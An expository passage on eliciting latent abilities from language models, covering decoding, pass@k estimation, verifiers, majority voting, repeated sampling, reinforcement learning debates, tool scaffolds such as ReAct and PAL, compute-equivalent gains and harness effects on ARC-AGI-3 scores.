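Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that the text a model assigns the highest probability is not its best open-ended writing. They had a GPT-2 model with 762 million weights continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, using several decoding methods.

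Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, which is the same as sampling at temperature 0. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step (16 in this case) and extends all of them. The table shows how many passages ended in a loop, meaning that a phrase was repeated at least three times. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave each token, so predictable text has low perplexity.

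| Source of the text | Ended in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |

The model gave the tokens in human text an average probability of about 8%, compared with 67% for text it generated by greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that people avoid stating the obvious, so they keep switching to less predictable words when they write. A model that always picks the most likely token easily falls into a loop, because each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable.

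Sampling from the full distribution avoids loops but often produces nonsense. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together have a noticeable chance of being picked. If their total probability were 3% at each step (an invented figure), a 200-token passage would contain about six of them, and the model would then continue from those mistakes. In one sample about stranded whales, GPT-2 made up the word "umidauda", apparently for a kind of bird.

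Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales their probabilities and draws from that set. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 20%, 12% and 8%, a *p* of 0.9 keeps the first three and a *p* of 0.5 keeps only the first. Top-k sampling always keeps the same number of tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps fewer when a few tokens hold most of the probability and more when it is spread widely. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gave a theoretical reason why such cut-offs work, proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero true probability.

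A tester who used greedy decoding would have seen GPT-2 get stuck in nearly three-quarters of the passages, and could easily have concluded that it could not write a paragraph.

OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 had a "best of" setting that generated several complete answers and kept the most probable one. Early users found this very helpful for difficult questions with one right answer. With poems, it made GPT-3 more likely to repeat itself or reproduce a poem it had memorised, as one would expect from the GPT-2 results.

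### Codex and HumanEval

Researchers can score a program by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python code from the code-sharing site GitHub. To test the models, the researchers created HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that they wrote by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems.

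Each HumanEval prompt gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and its solution counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's unit tests, of which there are 7.7 on average. The researchers preferred this to comparing the program's text with a reference solution, because wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than working ones did.

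The researchers reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million weights | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion weights | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

GPT-3 solved none of the problems with one sample. Most of the difference between GPT-3 and Codex comes from training rather than elicitation. OpenAI trained Codex on 100 billion tokens of code, a third as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on in total, and starting from a GPT-3 model gave no better results than starting from scratch. But Codex's own rise from 28.8% to 72.3% (70.2% in the paper's abstract) came from repeated sampling, with no change to its weights.

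Repeated sampling helps most on problems that a model solves occasionally. Chen and colleagues gave the success rate of the largest Codex model on three problems, and the other columns follow if the samples are independent:

| Problem | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | nearly 100% |
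| Undo a code that rotates groups of three letters | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

A single attempt at the last problem would almost certainly have failed. But the number of samples needed can grow quickly. When the researchers described a function as a chain of simple operations, each added operation cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three, so keeping the same chance of at least one success would take about two to three times as many samples.

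Codex was also sensitive to its prompt. If the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it otherwise could, even when the prompt included an instruction to write correct code. This gap increased with model size.

### Why more samples call for a higher temperature

For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of 100 answers is right, so it rewards variety.

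Suppose a test has two problems, and a model's four possible answers to each have the 60%, 20%, 12% and 8% probabilities used above. On one problem the likeliest answer is right, and on the other the second likeliest is. The average scores would be:

| Temperature | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 81.6% |
| 1 | 40% | 94.6% |

Temperature 0 is best for one sample, but taking ten samples at that setting produces the same answer ten times. A tester who chose the temperature that scored best with one sample and kept it for repeated sampling would underestimate what the model could produce.

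### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance that *k* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A tester doesn't know *p* and has to estimate pass@k from samples. Taking *k* samples and recording whether any is correct gives the right value on average, but the result varies a lot from run to run.

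Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of samples, *n*, and counted the correct ones, *c*. They then calculated how often a random group of *k* samples would contain no correct answer. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* samples from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of these groups contain only failures. This gives

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

For 20 samples with 2 correct and a *k* of 5, the calculation is

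1 − C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) = 1 − 8,568 / 15,504 ≈ 0.45.

The estimate is unbiased because any *k* of the *n* samples are independent samples from the model. Each group of *k* therefore contains only failures with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and averaging over all the groups doesn't change that expected value. If fewer than *k* samples fail, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

Putting the observed success rate, 2/20, into the first formula gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. This method gives estimates that are too low on average because it is equivalent to putting each sample back after drawing it, so the same failure can count twice.

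The testers do this for each problem (with 200 samples in the Codex experiments) and average the results. They can't calculate pass@10 from the average pass@1. If every HumanEval problem had been equally hard for Codex, its 28.8% success rate with one try would have risen to about 97% with ten. The actual figure was 46.8%, because Codex nearly always solved some problems and almost never solved others.

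Pass@k also depends on the quality of the tests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) manually checked one passing solution for each of 50 HumanEval problems their model had solved, and estimated that 30% were wrong despite passing every test. Taking more samples makes it more likely that a wrong program will pass, so some of the gain at high *k* may be false. The estimate comes from a small sample and a different model, so it can't be used to correct Codex's scores.

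### Training a model to rate solutions

A user who wants one answer needs a way to choose among the samples. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used a verifier to do this for school mathematics problems, and PaLM later beat its record.

To train the verifier, the researchers had a fine-tuned GPT-3 generate 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. The verifier learned to predict these labels, then ranked 100 new solutions to each test problem.

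Using a trained verifier to rank sampled solutions raised the full GPT-3's score on GSM8K from 35% to 55%. A model with 6 billion weights and a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion, so ranking improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. The verifier only helped when it was trained on thousands of labelled problems.

For the smaller model, accuracy rose as the number of sampled solutions per problem increased to 400, then fell, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly. Pass@k, by contrast, cannot fall as *k* rises.

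As the solution-writing model trained for longer, the percentage of problems it solved on one try kept rising, but the percentage it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked early and then dropped sharply. The model had become overconfident and produced less varied solutions. Cobbe and colleagues therefore stopped training it after two passes through the data.

They extended the trend across model sizes and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need 10¹⁶ weights, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to reach 80%. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion weights and a verifier, or 68.2% without the verifier. The developers had fine-tuned the model on problems and solutions written by a larger OpenAI model. The estimate assumed that the training problems stayed the same, so it was a poor guide to what a different method could achieve.

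### A million attempts at one problem

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions, took repeated sampling much further. Li and colleagues trained models with up to 41 billion weights on GitHub code and then on competition problems. To get varied programs, they sampled half in Python and half in C++ and put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompts.

AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem but could submit only ten. It first ran every program on the example inputs that come with competition problems and discarded those that gave wrong outputs, which removed about 99%. It then ran the remaining programs on new inputs written by another model, grouped those that gave the same outputs and submitted one program from each of the largest groups. Larger groups are more likely to be correct because correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones can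 fail in many ways.

| Programs generated per problem | Problems solved with ten submissions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% |

Each tenfold increase in sampling added about four points on average. Without the filter, generating more programs did not help, because the ten submissions were then chosen at random. Even with filtering and grouping, the system scored well below what perfect selection from the same programs would have achieved.

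The solve rates may be somewhat inflated, since the tests often accepted programs that were too slow for a real competition. In a stricter evaluation, the researchers simulated entering AlphaCode in ten recent contests on the competition site Codeforces, which judged the submissions. AlphaCode ranked, on average, in the top 54.3% of participants.

### Voting on the answer

A mathematics problem usually has no example tests to filter solutions by, but different solutions can reach the same final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought for each problem and took the most common answer. The method needed no further training and no verifier.

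| Model on GSM8K | Greedy answer | Majority of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion weights | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| code-davinci-001 | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Wang and colleagues listed both code-davinci models, which belong to the Codex series, as "GPT-3", although their scores differ by more than 45 points.

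Voting works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. It can succeed on a problem that the model gets right only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are all different. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick it, even though pass@40 is almost 100%. Voting also requires a program that can recognise when two answers are the same, so it suits numerical answers better than essays.

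Weighting each vote by the solution's length-adjusted probability gave PaLM 74.1%, about the same as simply counting votes. The model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities, so it could often produce the right answer without those probabilities showing which answer was right.

### Producing a right answer and picking it out

Two experiments by Chen and colleagues show how much the method of choosing a sample matters. Codex-S is a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions, and APPS is another set of programming problems.

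| Test | One sample | One answer chosen from many | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S on HumanEval, 100 samples | 37.7% | 44.5%, by average token probability | 77.5% |
| Codex on introductory APPS problems, 1,000 samples | 4.1% | 22.8%, by passing three example tests | 25.0% |

On APPS, three examples from the problem statement were enough to recover nearly all of the benefit of 1,000 samples. On HumanEval, the model's own probabilities recovered only about a sixth of the benefit of repeated sampling. Ranking programs by their total probability, rather than the average per token, could do slightly worse than picking at random, probably because every extra token lowers the total, which favours short, incomplete programs.

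Repeated sampling helps a user only if they can test the answers, rank them better than chance, or rely on the right one being the most common. Otherwise, a high pass@k doesn't help, because a randomly chosen answer is still right with probability pass@1, however large *k* is.

In a test of dangerous abilities, the relevant score depends on how easily a person could check and repeat attempts. Someone trying to break into a computer system can often see whether an attempt worked, so pass@k is relevant, with *k* set to the number of attempts they could make. If checking an answer takes an expensive experiment, or a failed attempt alerts the target, the single-try score may be closer to the real risk. One objection to using a very large *k* is that enough random samples would eventually contain any answer.

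### Repeated sampling on real software problems

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of problems reported in real software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one sample and 56% at least once in 250 samples. The best single-sample system at the time solved 43%. The percentage solved at least once often rose by a similar amount with each doubling of the number of samples, much as it had with AlphaCode.

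The 56% and 43% measure different things, since the 56% allows 250 attempts and an automatic check. A developer who already has good tests for the problem can benefit from all 250 attempts, but one who has to read and judge the proposed repairs would probably benefit much less.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or find it?

Developers now commonly train models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem many times, an automatic check identifies the successful attempts, and training makes the tokens in those attempts more probable. The method raises single-try scores, which many people took as evidence that it teaches models new ways to reason.

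*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) disputes this. It found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning through sampling, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training continued. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, could extend that range.

Two invented problems show how a model can improve and narrow together:

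| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better if a user samples only one answer, but the base model is better if the user can sample 500 answers and check them. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen this pattern in ordinary fine-tuning, where longer training raised scores for a single try but lowered them for 100 tries.

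*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones. The basic method has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. In principle, a curriculum addresses this because practice on easier problems may produce occasional successes on the hard ones, which training can then build on.

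The dispute partly depends on what counts as having an ability. A model gives almost any text some probability, so showing that the base model could produce a solution means little without knowing how often it does. Describing the training as elicitation seems reasonable if the base model succeeds once in 50 tries, but is much less convincing if it would succeed once in a billion, because nobody could use that ability. The evidence of narrowing is a serious problem for the claim that reinforcement learning generally adds abilities, but it concerns particular training methods and doesn't show that no method could add them.

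### Getting reasoning from base models without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more probable, a better sampling method might have a similar effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports a method that raised a base model's single-answer performance to about the level of a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes above it. The method used no additional training and no outside check on the answers.

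The method samples from what the paper calls a power distribution. It raises the probability of each *complete* text to a power α greater than 1, then rescales:

p_α(text) = p(text)^α / Σ p(other text)^α,

where the sum covers every possible text. Lowering the temperature applies a power to each *token* separately, which can have a different effect. Suppose a solution can start in two ways (the figures are invented). Opening A has a probability of 60% and leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each complete text has 6%. Opening B has 40% and leads to only one continuation.

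| Sampling method | Chance of opening A | Chance of opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 18% | 82% |

The lower temperature favours A because it is the more likely first token, while the power distribution favours B because it leads to the single most probable complete text. Using the power distribution could help with reasoning if a promising first step often leads to many weak solutions and a less obvious one leads to a clear solution.

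It is infeasible to add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so the method approximates the distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a change and accepts or rejects it according to the probabilities. This takes more computation than generating one answer in the usual way. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) proposes a variant that uses the spread of the model's next-token probabilities to guide the sampling.

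The success of power sampling is a little surprising, because earlier work had found that GPT-2's most probable passages were repetitive and that PaLM's probabilities barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. But power sampling doesn't simply take the most probable text, and a mathematical solution is more constrained than a story. The base models may also have become better at giving sound reasoning a high probability. The result is evidence that single-try tests miss much of what base models can do, though it doesn't show that sampling can replace everything reinforcement learning adds.

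Some developers now account for this when testing base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that longer worked examples generally improved scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test. On harder problems, examples could limit how long a model reasoned, so the developers left them out, sampled many answers and reported pass@k. Tested this way, base models from two other companies could solve difficult tasks, even when few samples succeeded.

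## Giving language models search, calculators and multi-step programs

Even with better prompts and repeated sampling, a model still has to do its own arithmetic and rely on facts from its training data. In 2021, several research groups began connecting language models to calculators, search engines and other programs that could do part of a task. Some groups trained the model to use the tool, while others only described or demonstrated the tool in the prompt. Success without such training is better evidence that the model already had the abilities it needed.

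### How a scaffold works

A language model outputs only text, so a scaffold has to turn some of that text into actions. Suppose a scaffold offers three commands (search, calculate and finish), and the prompt explains them and then asks a question. At the end of the run, the text might look like this, with arrows marking the lines that the scaffold added:

```
Question: How many years after the Eiffel Tower
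did the Golden Gate Bridge open?
search[Eiffel Tower]
  → ... opened to the public in 1889 ...
search[Golden Gate Bridge]
  → ... opened in 1937 ...
calculate[1937 - 1889]
  → 48
finish[48]
```

The scaffold produces this text in a loop:

1. It runs the model on the prompt until the model has written a complete command.
2. It pauses the model and carries out the command, such as a search.
3. It adds the result to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.
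4. It repeats these steps until the model writes the finish command or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The weights stay the same, and the search results affect the next token just as any other part of the prompt does. The model can answer without knowing either date if it searches for the right things, finds the dates in the results and writes each command in a form the scaffold accepts. If it writes "look up the Eiffel Tower" instead of a valid command, a simple scaffold will do nothing, and the tester may record a failure that has little to do with the model's knowledge or reasoning.

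The text also grows with every step. Once it is too long for the model to take in, the scaffold has to delete or summarise some of it, and how it does this can affect the score as much as the tools do.

### Calculators and Python programs

Cobbe and colleagues, who trained verifiers for school mathematics problems, also gave their models a calculator, because even the largest model often made arithmetic errors. They fine-tuned the models on solutions with added annotations, each containing a calculation and its result, so the models learned to write these annotations themselves. At test time, whenever a model began an annotation, the calculator supplied the result. All the models had the calculator, so the gain from adding a verifier doesn't show how much the calculator helped.

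A calculator helped little when researchers only prompted the model. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) reports that in earlier experiments with chain-of-thought prompts, a calculator raised GSM8K scores by 2.3 points for Codex and 1.7 for PaLM. About half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so many of the sums were easy anyway.

Gao and colleagues handed over more of the work. They prompted code-davinci-002, a Codex model, with a few problems whose solutions were short Python programs, and did no further training. If a theatre sells 1,284 tickets at $37 each and refunds 96 of them, the model might write:

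```
tickets_sold = 1284
tickets_refunded = 96
price = 37
answer = (tickets_sold - tickets_refunded) * price
```

A Python interpreter runs the program and returns 43,956. The result does not go back to the model, so this scaffold runs the loop only once.

The researchers also made a harder version of GSM8K, called GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. The table gives the scores of code-davinci-002 on both versions:

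| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Python program, run by an interpreter | 72.0% | 61.2% |

With chain of thought, the model scored more than 40 points lower when the problems used larger numbers. Gao and colleagues compared its written reasoning on 25 questions with and without the larger numbers and found it nearly identical in 16 cases. So the low score on GSM-Hard came mostly from bad arithmetic, though a tester could easily have mistaken it for a failure to understand the problems.

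The interpreter was essential. When the model had to work out its program's result itself, it scored only 23.2% on GSM8K, far below ordinary chain of thought. This is probably because a program like the one above names the intermediate quantities without calculating them, which leaves all the arithmetic for the final answer.

The method was still sensitive to the prompt. In one comparison on arithmetic problems, replacing meaningful variable names with single letters lowered the score from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain of thought. Variable names don't affect how an interpreter runs a program, so the model must have written worse programs. Using the tool also required a model that could program fairly well. Text-davinci-001, an earlier OpenAI model, did worse with Python than with chain of thought, while its two successors did better.

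### WebGPT and its trained use of a browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) described a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to answer questions using a text-based web browser. At each step, the scaffold gave the model a summary that included the question and part of the current page. The model replied with a command to search with Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or save a quotation. The scaffold then started a fresh prompt, so the model's only record of earlier steps was what the new summary contained. When the browsing ended, the model wrote an answer from the quotations it had saved.

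The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser. They also collected comparisons between pairs of answers and used about 16,000 of them to train a reward model. Their best system generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

They tested it on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Much of this success came from repeated sampling, since the judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same fine-tuned model 68% of the time.

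Nakano and colleagues wrote that a model without this training could not use the browser, because it would not know the format of the commands. They thought GPT-3 already had many of the other abilities the task required, such as understanding a page and writing an answer from it. If so, the training mainly taught GPT-3 how to operate the browser. But the training also taught it which sources and answers people preferred, and the results don't separate these effects. WebGPT is therefore much weaker evidence of a latent ability than a system that uses the same tool after reading a few examples.

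On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were true and informative. It beat GPT-3 on both measures, even though with one of the prompts GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, which counts as true but uninformative. But web access also introduced new errors. WebGPT sometimes quoted very unreliable sources, and one answer included the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

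### Chained prompts and robots

Other researchers built multi-step systems with prompting alone. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) linked prompts so that the output from one became part of the next. A writer could use one prompt to list the faults in a draft, a second to suggest a remedy for each fault and a third to rewrite the draft. Zachary Robertson had done something similar by hand in 2020, when he used two copies of GPT-3 to add up a list. A chain makes each step easier for the model and lets the user correct mistakes along the way. But the person who designs the chain plans how to do the task, so the chain's success is weak evidence that the model could have made the plan.

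SayCan, a robot control system from April 2022, also divided the work. According to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), it prompted a language model to suggest actions and used a second model to rerank them based on what the robot could do in its surroundings. If someone asks for help with a spill, for example, the language model might suggest a mop when the room has only a sponge, and the second model can then favour the sponge. SayCan thus drew on the language model for general knowledge of how people do such tasks and got its information about the room from elsewhere.

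A later system, Inner Monologue, added reports from the robot's surroundings to the prompt, so the language model could react if an action failed.

### ReAct and its critics

In October 2022, Yao and colleagues combined this kind of loop with chain-of-thought reasoning. In ReAct, the model writes a "thought" about what to do next, then a command, and the scaffold adds the result to the text. A thought has no effect outside the text, but it can help the model keep track of a plan or decide what to search for.

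The main experiments used the 540-billion-weight PaLM with one to six worked examples and no further training. They covered four tests:

- HotpotQA has questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles.
- Fever has claims to check against Wikipedia.
- ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, such as finding a piece of paper and examining it under a lamp.
- WebShop is a simulated shopping site with over a million real products.

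The table gives the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks. For ALFWorld, it shows the best result from six prompts.

| Method | HotpotQA | Fever | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, no tools | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Chain of thought, no tools | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Commands without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| System trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

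On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse with Wikipedia than chain of thought did without it. The researchers read 50 of ReAct's failures and found that 23% came from unhelpful search results and 47% from reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thoughts and commands in a loop. They suspected that greedy decoding partly caused the loops. Chain of thought invented facts or reasoning in 56% of its failures. Switching between the two methods when one seemed to be failing raised the score to 35.1%.

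In another 29% of ReAct's failures, the answer was right but did not match the reference answer closely enough. If this share held for all its failures, strict matching would have lowered its score by about 21 points. Chain of thought had nearly as many such cases, so correcting the scores would hardly change how the two methods compare.

The gains were larger on ALFWorld and WebShop, where the model had to take actions to finish a task. ReAct's 71% on ALFWorld is the score of the best of six prompts, picked after seeing the results, and the average was 57%. But even the worst prompt scored 48%, compared with 37% for the best run of a system trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of task. PaLM could therefore do many of these tasks without training on them, and thoughts helped it even when the commands were the same.

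Prompting worked much less well on smaller models. On HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods for PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights. After the researchers fine-tuned these models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, ReAct became the best method, and the 62-billion-weight model outperformed the 540-billion-weight model using any of the four prompting methods. A tester who had only prompted the smaller models could have wrongly concluded that tools could not help them.

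*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct performed well on tasks such as ALFWorld because the examples closely resembled the test task, rather than because they mixed thoughts with commands. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could affect the results. Yao and colleagues did use examples of the same type of household task they were testing. If the criticism is right, ReAct is poor evidence that PaLM could plan an unfamiliar kind of task. PaLM still completed games that were not in the prompt, and anyone with similar examples could have gotten it to do so.

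### Expressing a gain as extra training

A 10-point improvement on HotpotQA isn't directly comparable to a 10-point improvement on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. "Compute" here means the amount of calculation used to train a model. The method has four steps:

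1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Add the technique, such as a tool or a better prompt, and measure the new performance *p\**.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* needed to train a model that reaches *p\** without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Suppose a model scores 40% on its own and 55% with a calculator. If it would need five times as much training compute to score 55% without the calculator, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

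Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with the technique had beaten a larger model without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower limit on the gain. For example, Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-weight model with a verifier had outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-weight GPT-3, which took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the verifier was more than 26.

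| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | About the same |
| WebGPT | Over 13 | 0.01% | About the same |
| Few-shot examples | Over 26 on SuperGLUE | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
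| LATS, a scaffold that explores several lines of action | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | 80 times |
| Verifier with 100 solutions | Over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and the additional training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The gains varied a lot between tasks. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, showed no significant improvement in translation even though one of its tools was a translation system.

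Some of the estimates look less convincing when checked against the original results. The WebGPT estimate comes from a comparison in which using eight times as many demonstrations helped more than enlarging the model from 13 to 175 billion weights. All the models in that comparison already had the browser, so the estimate reflects the value of more demonstrations rather than of web access. The few-shot estimate uses the full GPT-3's zero-shot SuperGLUE average, which the spurious 0% on Word in Context had lowered by about six points.

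A large gain can also mean that extra training barely improves performance on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of over 220 for WebGPT with repeated sampling on TruthfulQA. But larger GPT-3 models did not give a higher percentage of truthful and informative answers on that test, so there may be no realistic increase in training compute that would have matched the improvement. They acknowledge this problem in general terms, and they also acknowledge that researchers tend to publish the comparisons that make their methods look best.

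The estimates also depend on how well the developers trained the models. PaLM had too little training for its size, which inflates the estimated gain from chain of thought. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they used data from newer models. Multiplying the gains from several techniques would be wrong, because techniques that help with the same task probably overlap.

The measure works worst for scaffolds that let a model act. If a model can't browse the web or run code without a scaffold, no amount of training compute gives it the same score, and *C′* does not exist. The table has a figure for LATS only because a model can also attempt HumanEval without a scaffold. On HotpotQA, the researchers had to extrapolate. GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with perhaps ten times the compute, while LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, so they estimated that LATS was equivalent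 to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. They called this estimate very uncertain because it relies on a trend drawn through two points. The estimates are better evidence that cheap techniques can improve performance as much as a large increase in training compute than of the size of the gain from any particular technique.

### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

Scaffolds still make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions, and the score depends partly on how few actions the model takes compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with the Provider Adapter harness.

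The main difference was what Astra could keep between requests. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations through a process called compaction. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

The two headline scores come from different settings for how much reasoning Astra did, but the difference is just as clear at each setting:

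| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at its lowest setting than with the Standard harness at its highest, and for less money. On runs that succeeded with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used about half as many tokens.

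Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Keeping the reasoning and compacting older messages instead of deleting them raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in attributing a low score to the harness, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra make the explanation much more credible.

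ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to use for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It uses the Provider Adapter score to show how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it, and plans to report both. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. But the Standard score would seriously underestimate what Astra's users could get from it.

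Neither harness let Astra run code. ARC Prize also tried a third, PRO-LONG, which did, and Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

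## Abilities found after release, and what they meant for release decisions

Outside users and researchers found many of the methods described so far after developers had released the models. So a developer has to decide whether to release a model without knowing everything it can do. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can restrict or end access when someone finds a dangerous ability. Once it publishes the weights, it can't get them back, and anyone with a copy can apply elicitation methods invented later.

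### GPT-2 in stages

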